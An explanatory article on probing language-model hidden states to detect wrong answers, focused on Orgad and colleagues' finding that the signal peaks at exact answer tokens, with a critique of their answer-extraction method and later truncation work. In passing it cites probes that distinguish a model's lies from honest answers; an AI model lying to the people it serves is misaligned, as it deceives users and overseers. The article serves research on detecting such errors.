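# Where language models carry signals of their own correctness: answer tokens and intermediate layers

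## Hidden states, probes and the positions where they can be read

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it writes, it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in the text. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers on these numbers to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right, often with much better accuracy than chance. The correctness signal is the information that makes this prediction possible.

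A model produces a list of numbers, its hidden state, for each token at each layer. A classifier can take any of these lists as its input, and the choice matters a good deal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, which earlier studies had seldom examined separately.

### From tokens to vectors

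The models are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and Mistral. Such a model splits its input into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of similar blocks called layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms each vector separately. The resulting vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

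A language model produces one hidden state per token at each layer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, which each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. In either model, a question and response totaling 50 tokens produce 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers.

When a decoder-only model computes the vector for a token, it can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Adding text on the right therefore leaves the existing hidden states unchanged. After "The capital of Connecticut is", the hidden state at "is" has the same value whether the next word is "Hartford" or "Boston". *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) contrasts GPT-2, which conditions only on the text before a token, with BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks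 and also uses the text after it.

Developers train these models to predict the next token. The model assigns a text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the probability

$$\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

and training adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. To make a prediction after $N$ tokens, the model takes the last layer's hidden state for token $N$, written $h_{L,N}$, and multiplies it by a matrix $E^\top$ with one column for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one score per candidate token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

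$$u = h_{L,N}\,E^\top, \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(u).$$

The last layer produces a vector for every token, but *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that the model uses only the latest token's vector to predict the next token.

Position names refer to the input token rather than the output token, so it is easy to be off by one. The hidden state at "is" produces the word "Hartford". The hidden state at "Hartford" is the first whose input includes the answer, and it produces the comma that follows.

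The training objective has no term for whether an answer is correct, so any correctness signal must be a by-product of training. Azaria and Mitchell gave a reason to expect one. A false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this, while the true version is more likely to be followed by text about other planets. To predict both continuations well, a model must represent the two cases differently. Azaria and Mitchell also suspected that the last layer might not be the best place to look for this difference, because it is mostly devoted to predicting the next token.

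### The question, the response and the label

Orgad and colleagues take a question $q_i$ with a known answer $y_i$, let the model write a response $\hat{y}_i$, and compare the response with the known answer. The correctness label $z_i$ is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. A detector must predict $z_i$ from the model's own computations, without a search engine or a second model to check the facts.

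A free response seldom matches the reference answer word for word, so they used a rule to label correctness. The rule generally counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer and no wrong alternative comes earlier. They checked the rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. However, it marked some right answers as wrong on a version of the Natural Questions dataset that supplies a supporting passage, so they had an instruction-tuned language model grade those responses instead. They left out refusals, which are too easy to classify as incorrect.

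A dataset built this way is specific to one model, because each label records whether that model's response was correct. The same question can be labeled 1 for Llama and 0 for Mistral. Several older studies instead predicted either the difficulty of the question or the truth of a standalone statement, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores for predicting response correctness.

### The probe

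A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression. For the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$, the probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_{l,t} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the estimated probability that the response is correct. Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

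$$-\sum_i \left[ z_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term penalises large weights. Orgad and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, and saw no significant difference when they tried others. They trained on 80 per cent of the training data, kept 20 per cent for validation, and measured performance on separate test questions. Each combination of layer and position gets a probe of its own.

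"The hidden state at layer $l$" is ambiguous, because a layer computes several vectors for each token. Orgad and colleagues read the output of the MLP. In preliminary tests they also tried the output of the attention heads and the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), and found no significant difference.

Instead of logistic regression, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. A more flexible classifier might just memorise its training examples, so they shuffled the true and false labels at random and trained again. Training accuracy was 62.5 per cent with shuffled labels and 86.4 per cent with the real ones, so memorising cannot explain all of the fit. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a probe that needs no optimisation. Its weight vector is the difference between the mean hidden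 states of true and false statements. They argue that, to reduce interference from another, overlapping feature, logistic regression can tilt its weights away from the direction that encodes truth.

A successful probe of any kind shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. As Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, a hidden state can encode something that has no influence on what the model writes.

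### Scoring a probe with AUC

The standard measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

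AUC does not depend on the threshold between "probably right" and "probably wrong". With a threshold of 0.5, the probe above classifies only three of the five answers correctly, although it ranks them fairly well. Azaria and Mitchell saw the same problem on a larger scale when they tested their classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. The classifier that read the last layer had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 62 per cent, because it labelled too many sentences true. After they used 30 per cent of the sentences to set a higher threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to about 71 per cent.

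AUC also does not reflect how common wrong answers are. If a model is wrong on only one question in a hundred, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Names for the positions

The question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" could get the response that Orgad and colleagues use as their example, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". For illustration, we assume that the response ends with a full stop after "city" and that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "Hartford" into "Hart" and "ford".

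| Position | Token in the example | Text the hidden state can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-question token | "?" | The question alone |
| Token before the answer | "is" | The question and the opening words of the response |
| First answer token | "Hart" | The same, plus the first piece of the answer |
| Last answer token | "ford" | Everything up to and including the full answer |
| Token after the answer | "," | The full answer and the comma |
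| Second-to-last token | "city" | The response except its final full stop |
| Last generated token | "." | The whole response |

The end-of-question token is defined as the last token of the prompt, so if a chat model's prompt ends with a formatting marker, the end-of-question token is that marker, not the question mark. If the answer is a single token, that token is both the first and the last answer token.

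"Hart" and "ford" together are the exact answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues define these as the tokens whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, disregarding whatever the model writes afterwards. Replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" makes the response wrong, but "iconic" is not an exact answer token because the response stays correct if it is replaced with "old".

Another option is mean pooling, which gives the probe the average of all tokens' hidden states at one layer instead of the hidden state at a single position.

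These options take different amounts of work. The last generated token is always at index −1 and the second-to-last at −2, and the end of the question is known before generation starts. The answer's position varies from response to response, so researchers have to locate it each time. This is probably a large part of why the fixed positions became the defaults.

### What studies read by default from 2022 to 2024

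Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a given question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. They added an output unit, which they trained and read only at the last token of the prompt and question, before the model generated an answer. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the new unit, so this was not a probe in the sense above, and it scored questions rather than particular responses.

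Azaria and Mitchell read the hidden state of the final word of each statement at five of the 32 layers (16, 20, 24, 28 and the last). Their main dataset had 6,084 short, ready-made statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", about half true and half false. They suggested using hidden states from every word of a statement in future work.

Marks and Tegmark also used short statements, but picked their position by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended in a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". They then measured how far each swap shifted the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. Hidden states over the statement's last word and its closing punctuation were among those with a strong effect. They chose to analyze layer 15 at the punctuation mark.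 At the last word, the most prominent differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word rather than whether the statement was true, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether hidden states reveal that a question can't be answered from the passage supplied with it, which is again different from correctness. They trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, using the last layer at what they describe as the first generated token. Orgad and colleagues list the study among those that probe the end of the prompt. Both descriptions can fit the same vector, since a decoder-only model produces the first generated token from the hidden state at the last prompt token. By 2024, probing the end of the response was routine. *Truth is Universal* (2024), for example, used layer 12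 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the last token of the response to distinguish lies from honest answers.

Short texts made the choice of token position look unimportant. In "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", the final word determines whether the statement is true, so a rule that reads the last token happens to read the answer. If the sentence ends with a full stop, the rule reads the token just after the answer. Many studies of generated answers also kept the text short. According to Orgad and colleagues, earlier work often limited the model to a single token or used few-shot prompts, in which worked examples lead the model to reply in the same brief form. This had a practical purpose. Kadavath and colleagues put ten examples in their trivia prompts because they graded answers by comparing strings, and an extra sentence would have disrupted the grading. But if the whole response is "Hartford", the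 first answer token, the last answer token and the last generated token are within a word of one another, so comparing them can reveal little.

Orgad and colleagues let the models answer at any length on all their datasets except a set of film reviews, where the models needed one worked example to keep to the permitted labels. In a free response, the answer can come dozens of tokens before the end, so the last token may not be part of it.

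Reading the last generated token was harmless when answers were short, but it has remained the default for longer ones. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, still describe it as the common heuristic. It does no damage in some current work. *LUMOS* (2026) searches across layers for the best one and reads only the final token, but each input is a question followed directly by one of the answer choices, so the final token belongs to the answer.

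## The experiment that mapped correctness signals across tokens and layers

In a paper released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Orgad and colleagues had four models answer questions in free text. They trained probes at every layer and at different points along the response to find where the probes best predicted whether the answer was right.

### Models, questions and responses

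The experiment used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have roughly seven and eight billion parameters. It included a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from ten datasets.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | Open |
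| HotpotQA | Combine several facts from memory | Open |
| HotpotQA with context | Answer the same kind of question with Wikipedia documents supplied | Open |
| Natural Questions with context | Answer real Google queries with a Wikipedia text supplied | Open |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a given character in a given film | Open |
| Math | Solve short word problems | Open, usually a number |
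| Winobias | Decide which of two professions a gendered pronoun refers to | One of two |
| Winogrande | Decide which of two things a pronoun refers to | One of two |
| NLI | Judge whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or undetermined | One of three labels |
| IMDB | Classify a film review as positive or negative | One of two labels |

The datasets cover several kinds of error besides wrong facts. In the Winobias sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, but language models often pick the profession that fits the stereotype. A typical Math problem says that John's bike ride is 15 miles and Jill's is 5 miles shorter, then asks how far Jim travels if he goes 20 per cent as far as Jill. The answer is 2 miles, but a model can get it wrong by misreading the problem or making an arithmetic mistake.

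Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions. Winobias had about 1,500 in each split, and Math had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing, so the Math results are the noisiest.

The models answered by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step. Each question therefore has exactly one response, so a probe could reach a high AUC by recognising hard questions, without judging the answers. A probe at the end-of-question token can only judge the question, since no answer exists yet, and it still reached an AUC of 0.76 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Only improvement above that score could come from the answer itself.

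Orgad and colleagues labelled the responses with the string-matching rule described earlier and left out refusals. The share of correct answers varied widely. Mistral-7B solved 25 per cent of the Math problems and Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 89 per cent, so Llama's test set had only about 70 wrong answers. On TriviaQA, all four models answered between 63 and 69 per cent of questions correctly.

The results tables include a row called "Majority", for a detector that always predicts the more common label. Such a detector gives every response the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 by definition. The row's values, such as 0.63 and 0.89, instead match the models' accuracy on the questions. They are the share of answers that were right and can't be compared with the probes' AUCs.

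For each reading position $t$, they trained a probe at every layer $l$ and kept the layer that did best on the validation questions:

$$l^*(t) = \arg\max_{l}\ \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{validation}}(l,t).$$

They then measured AUC on the test questions at that layer. This makes the comparison between positions fairer, because the last generated token and the answer are each tested at the layer that suits them best, but it also means that adjacent figures in a table may come from different layers. Training and test questions came from the same dataset in this comparison. Probes transferred poorly between unlike tasks, so the figures below apply to a detector trained on questions of the same kind.

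### The map

Orgad and colleagues plotted AUC as a heat map, with the model's layers on one axis and tokens on the other. The tokens run from the last token of the question to the last token of the response. The paper includes the maps for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the maps for the other models are available with the code.

The correctness signal is already strong just after the prompt. It weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again towards the end of the response, though not to its earlier peak. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the datasets and models. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question and that the late one reflects features of the whole response, but they did not test these interpretations separately.

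They write that "middle to later layers" typically gave the best probes. The phrase is loose, and the evidence for it is the colouring of the maps. It means that the earliest layers were not usually the best choice, but it does not single out the exact middle of the network.

The results tables allow a partial check on the shape. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last answer token, 0.86 at the token after it, 0.73 at the second-to-last token of the response and 0.71 at the last. AUC clearly peaks at the answer. The rise at the end is from the trough after that peak, and AUC still finishes lower than it was at the end of the question.

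Other cases follow the pattern less closely. On IMDB, the same model's five values all lie between 0.92 and 0.97, so there is hardly a peak. With Llama-3-8B on Winobias, the last generated token gave an AUC of 0.59 and the end-of-question token 0.77. Across all 40 combinations of ten datasets and four models, the end-of-question token had a higher AUC than the last generated token in 12.

### The last token against the answer

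The table below compares the AUC at the two most important positions. In each cell, the first number is for the last generated token and the second is for the last exact answer token.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
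| HotpotQA with context | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Movies | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| Math | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.95 |
| Winobias | 0.65 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Winogrande | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.78 |
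| NLI | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
| IMDB | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.96 |

The answer token gave the higher AUC in 38 of the 40 cells. The average gain was about 0.09, but the gains varied widely. On Winobias with Llama-3-8B, AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.91, while on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose by only 0.02.

Changing position helps most consistently on Math, with gains of 0.13 to 0.18 in all four models. On TriviaQA, the gain is 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 0.01 for the base version of the same model. The size of the gain therefore depends on both the model and the task.

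Comparing the answer token with the last token alone also slightly favors the answer token, since another fixed position might work better. If we instead compare it with the best of the last token, the second-to-last token and the end of the question for each model and dataset, its average advantage falls to about 0.06. It is ahead in 35 of the 40 model-dataset pairs, level in two and behind in three. This is a hard test because the best fixed position is chosen using results on the test questions, which nobody would know in advance.

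### The tokens on either side

An answer such as "Hartford" can span several tokens, so Orgad and colleagues examined four positions around the answer: the token just before it, its first token, its last token and the token just after it. They skipped the token before if the response opened with the answer, and the token after if the response ended with it.

They report a stronger correctness signal at the last answer token than at either the first answer token or the token before it. Their tables give no AUC for the first answer token, so readers can judge the size of that difference only from the colours on the maps. One would expect this order from a model that reads left to right, since the last answer token is the first position that can draw on the whole answer.

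The paper does give figures for the token after the answer, and they are close to those for the last answer token. On TriviaQA, the two differ by at most 0.01 in every model. On Math, the token after the answer scores 0.01 or 0.02 lower. On Movies, it scores slightly higher in all four models.

The token after the answer does worse on some of the tasks with fixed answers. On Winobias, its score is 0.03 to 0.05 lower in every model, and on Winogrande with Llama-3-8B, the score drops from 0.65 to 0.57. With Mistral-7B, it drops from 0.84 to 0.75 on NLI and from 0.95 to 0.85 on IMDB.

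On IMDB with Mistral-7B, the last answer token and the second-to-last token of the response both have an AUC of 0.95 ± 0.004, while the token after the answer and the last generated token both have an AUC of 0.85 ± 0.007. The most likely explanation is that each pair is the same token, because the model wrote its label, then one more token, and stopped. If so, AUC fell by 0.10 from one token to the next in a response with no long text after the answer, so length can't be the whole reason the last token does worse.

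### Where the answer token loses

The last generated token gave a higher AUC than the answer token in only two cells of the table, both for base models on Movies. Mistral-7B had 0.79 at the last token and 0.78 at the answer, and Llama-3-8B had 0.82 and 0.80. The token just after the answer did at least as well as the last token, at 0.80 and 0.82. Position seems to matter little for these models on Movies, and even the end-of-question token gave 0.77 with Mistral-7B. Perhaps whether the model is right depends mostly on how famous the film is, which the model can represent before it names anyone, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from other explanations.

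The remaining exception is larger. On NLI with Mistral-7B, the probe's AUC was 0.88 at the end-of-question token, before the model had answered, and 0.84 at the last answer token, with a reported margin of 0.004 on each. One possible reason is that a base model may give the same label to most items. Whether it is right would then depend mainly on the item's correct label, which a probe can learn to predict from the question. This would explain the high AUC before the answer but not the drop after it.

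This cell deserves little weight, because in the other three models the answer token did better than the end-of-question token on NLI, by 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.17 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.03 for Llama-3-8B. The answer token did worse than a fixed position in three cases, all in base models, but its average gain over the last generated token was about the same in base and instruct models.

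In other cells, the answer token gives the best result, but that result is still poor. On Winogrande, Llama-3-8B reached only 0.65 at the answer and Mistral-7B 0.69. On HotpotQA with context, no model got above 0.77. Reading the right token does not help much if its hidden state contains little information about correctness.

### Token probabilities restricted to the answer

A probe is not the only detector that could profit from knowing where the answer is. A much simpler method takes the scores that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote and treats low scores as a warning. Orgad and colleagues calculated the mean, the minimum and the maximum of these scores, first over the whole response and then over the exact answer tokens alone. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $A$ is the set of answer tokens, the two versions of the minimum are

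$$S_{\text{response}} = \min_{1 \le i \le N} s_i, \qquad S_{\text{answer}} = \min_{i \in A} s_i .$$

The restriction makes sense in theory. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the lowest score may well fall on "iconic", because many other adjectives would have fitted, and that score has no bearing on whether Hartford is the capital.

They ran every version twice, once with the raw output scores (logits) and once with the probabilities that softmax computes from them. The AUCs below are for the minimum logit.

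| Model and dataset | Whole response | Answer tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winogrande | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, IMDB | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.78 | 0.57 |

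Restricting the score to the answer tokens helps or makes no difference on TriviaQA and Math, but on the two pronoun tasks it can remove what little signal there was. Both candidate answers appear in the sentence, so a model may copy either one with high confidence, and the copied word's score then has little to do with whether it is correct. The base models show no such loss on Winobias, but their whole-response scores carried no signal to begin with. Mistral-7B scored 0.45 with the whole response and 0.53 with the answer alone.

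On IMDB, restricting the logits to the answer tokens lowered AUC for Mistral-7B but raised it for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With Mistral-7B, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.57 for the minimum logit and from 0.88 to 0.57 for the mean. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUC for the minimum rose from 0.52 to 0.87. The fall in the base model comes mostly from using logits. When Orgad and colleagues used probabilities instead, restricting the mean to the answer lowered AUC only from 0.87 to 0.83. A logit is not very informative on its own, since softmax weighs it against the scores of every other candidate token, and these differ from one review to the next.

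They made the same change to a method from Kadavath and colleagues, in which the model is given its own answer and estimates whether it is true. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the exact-answer version raised AUC on TriviaQA from 0.66 to 0.74. On Winobias it lowered AUC from 0.45 to 0.40, so the model's estimates ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

How much a probe adds to these simple scores depends on the dataset. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, the lowest probability among the answer tokens reached an AUC of 0.85, and the probe at the last answer token reached 0.84. With Llama-3-8B, both reached 0.82. Someone who knew where the answer was could therefore have caught wrong trivia answers from these base models about as well without the probe. On Winobias with Mistral-7B, the lowest answer probability had an AUC of 0.58 and the probe 0.89, so the hidden state contains considerable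 information about correctness that the probability of the chosen word does not reflect.

A few cells in the appendix tables warrant caution. On NLI with Mistral-7B, the mean logit of the answer tokens has an AUC of 0.93, but their mean probability has an AUC of 0.02, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. The minimum and maximum of the same scores have AUCs of 0.48 or 0.49, which is chance level. The other models show nothing similar. The cause could be how the labels happen to split into tokens, or simply an error. In the same table, the "Majority" values for TriviaQA, Winobias and Math are identical to those of the instruct model, including the margins, even though Mistral-7B got 25 per cent of the Math problems right, not the 55 per cent listed. Neither oddity affects the probe results, but both are reasons to trust a pattern across many cells more than any single cell.

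### How they located the answers

Everything above depends on finding the answer inside the response. Orgad and colleagues did this with an automatic method, and used the definition of exact answer tokens only to check by hand that the method worked.

The researchers located the answer in each response in one of three ways. Where the possible answers formed a fixed set, they used simple rules. For open questions, they searched the response for the reference answer and, if it was there, took that as the answer. Otherwise, they gave the question and the response to Mistral-7B-Instruct and asked it to copy out the short answer. Their prompt contained two worked examples, including one in which the response never answers the question and the correct output is "NO ANSWER".

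They then checked that the extracted text occurred in the response, since a language model may paraphrase when told to copy. If it didn't, they repeated the extraction, making up to five attempts in total. They kept only the questions that yielded a valid answer, then used a plain search to find the token positions of the extracted text.

For open questions, this procedure treats right and wrong answers differently. The correctness label comes mostly from checking whether the response contains the reference answer. A response labelled correct therefore nearly always contains that text, and the string search finds it, while a response labelled wrong usually goes to the language model. As a result, knowing which method located the token is almost enough to know the label that the probe has to predict.

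### How the procedure could favour the answer tokens

The two routes may stop at slightly different places, which could distort the probe's results. Suppose a question's accepted answers include "United States", and a correct response contains "United States of America". A string search may stop at "States". If another response gives the wrong answer "People's Republic of China", the language model will probably copy the full name and end at "China". The probe would then get tokens from the middle of a name for correct answers and from the end of a name for wrong ones. It could score well by detecting this difference, without detecting whether the answers are correct.

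A search for the answer "2" could also stop at the first digit of "20 per cent" unless it guards against partial matches. This error could occur only where 2 is the right answer, because the language model, not the search, extracts wrong answers.

Any such difference would raise AUC at the answer tokens but not at the last generated token, which is at index −1 whatever the label. The bias, if it exists, would therefore inflate the gap that the experiment was designed to measure. It would also raise AUC at the token after the answer, whose position depends on the same search, so the good results there are not independent confirmation.

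Dropping questions for which the model gave no valid answer could also affect the results. On open questions, a response that contains the reference answer always passes the filter, so nearly all the dropped responses must be wrong. Orgad and colleagues dropped them deliberately to avoid bias, because a probe trained on some substitute token from these responses could have learned that a missing answer means a wrong answer. That reason is sound, but the filter could also make the last token look worse than it is in practice, because it removes responses that ramble without committing to an answer, and these may be easy to recognise from their last token.

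The paper's figures give a rough idea of how many responses this could affect. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each of the four models extracted the answers from its own responses and succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lowest success rate, and it answered 31 per cent of TriviaQA questions wrongly. If all its extraction failures involved wrong answers, and the main experiment had a similar failure rate, the filter would remove about one in six of its wrong answers. For the base models, it would remove about one in thirty.

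### The reply, and what the tables can settle

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could extract every answer, correct or not. They say they chose the mixed procedure for efficiency, since a string search takes almost no compute, and describe it as just one possible implementation. They offer the trial on 1,000 questions as proof that a model can do the job itself. The trial does show that extraction without the reference answer is feasible. However, they report how often extraction succeeded but give no AUC for probes trained at the positions found this way, so the bias could still be there.

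The best reason to believe that the answer token's advantage is real comes from comparing different kinds of task. Winobias, Winogrande, NLI and IMDB have fixed sets of answers, so the same kind of rule can find both right and wrong answers, without using a language model for only the wrong ones. If the mixed procedure had produced the advantage, the advantage should shrink or disappear on these four tasks. But the average gain over the last generated token is larger on them, at about 0.11, than on the six open tasks, where it is about 0.08.

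Results on the open datasets support the same conclusion, though less firmly. The researchers used the same extraction procedure on TriviaQA for all four models, yet the gains were 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14. On Movies, the answer token did slightly worse than the last token in both base models. A strong extraction artefact should appear wherever the procedure is used. A weaker one could still explain part of the gain in particular cells, especially with instruct models, which may phrase their answers in ways that make the two routes differ more.

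The best results came from probes on middle to later layers. If a probe were only detecting which kind of token it had been given, it should do nearly as well on early layers, where a hidden state still mostly reflects the identity of its own token. The result fits a signal that the model computes over several layers, but it does not rule out cruder clues, such as whether a name is complete, which may also take a few layers to compute.

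Wang and colleagues later objected that finding exact answer tokens requires the reference answer and often a second language model, neither of which a deployed detector can count on. This is true of the procedure Orgad and colleagues used on open questions, in both training and testing. But Orgad and colleagues' definition of exact answer tokens does not require a reference answer, and neither did the trial in which the models extracted their own answers.

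*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a later study of 12 models, also varied the token position. It trained logistic-regression probes on either the attention output or the MLP output at three positions: the last token of the whole response, the token just before the exact answer, and the last token of the exact answer. It reports "consistent trends" across all these configurations.

The main findings of *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* held whichever token the probe read. This does not establish that the answer token gives a higher AUC than the last token by the same margin as before, or show how much the mixed extraction procedure contributed to that margin. A direct test would run one extractor over all the original responses, without showing it the reference answers, and retrain the probes at the positions it finds.

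## What is lost at the final token, in averages and before the answer

Most detectors read the hidden state at the final token, at the end of the question, or averaged over all the tokens. Each of these can produce a low AUC even when the hidden states at the answer tokens contain a strong correctness signal. A reader who saw only the low AUC would wrongly conclude that the model's errors were hard to detect.

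### When the response runs on

Wang and colleagues studied what models write after they have answered. They put questions from five datasets to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and stopped generation at 30 tokens. Questions from CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA came with a passage to answer from, while those from HotpotQA and TriviaQA came without a passage.

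Mistral typically wrote one sentence and stopped, while Llama often continued until it reached the length limit. Llama sometimes contradicted itself. Its response to whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality began with "No", described both men as American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". Other responses drifted off topic or became repetitive. When asked for the birth date of an author of vampire romances, Llama gave one for Anne Rice and then started describing her books. When asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station is located, it answered "The Ozark Mountains", restated this as a full sentence, and had repeated most of that sentence when generation stopped.

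A probe at the last generated token reads the vector for whatever word came 30th, such as "of" or "series". In the nationality example, it reads the vector for "yes", the second of two incompatible answers. Attention lets these late vectors draw on all earlier tokens, so they may still contain information about the original answer. But the model computes them to predict the next word of a different sentence, and they vary with the digression as well as with the answer.

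### Cutting the response after its first sentence

Wang and colleagues' remedy is first-sentence truncation. A simple program cuts the response at the first full stop that is not part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or a person's initial. The probe then reads the last remaining token. The method needs neither the reference answer nor a second language model.

The method only approximates the answer token. The last token it leaves is usually a full stop, and it keeps any words between the answer and that full stop. For example, it would leave "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city." unchanged. It also assumes that the model answers in its first sentence, which is reasonable when the prompt asks for brevity.

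To measure the effect, they trained a small neural network on the hidden states of one layer, chosen by an automatic rule. They also ran six existing detection methods, most of which compare ten answers sampled from the model, on full and truncated responses. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | What it measures | Llama, full | Llama, truncated | Mistral, full | Mistral, truncated |
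|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden state at the last token | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Predictive entropy | How unsure the model is, from the probabilities of its samples | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Length-normalised entropy | The same, adjusted for length | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the samples differ in meaning | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lexical similarity | Overlap in wording | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
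| EigenScore | How widely the samples' hidden states spread | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions nearby hidden states occupy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The probe's AUC rose by an average of 0.15 with Llama and less than 0.02 with Mistral. Llama's gain was largest on SQuAD, from 0.64 to 0.89, and smallest on HotpotQA, from 0.78 to 0.83. Llama gained more than Mistral under all seven rules tried for choosing the layer, by 0.08 to 0.17 compared with at most 0.05. The gain was 0.07 to 0.08 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and for two smaller Llama models, with three billion and one billion parameters.

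Average scores in the table rose for every method, which Wang and colleagues describe as a consistent improvement, but some individual scores fell. With Mistral, the score fell by 0.016 for EigenScore on SQuAD and by 0.017 for semantic entropy on PsiLoQA.

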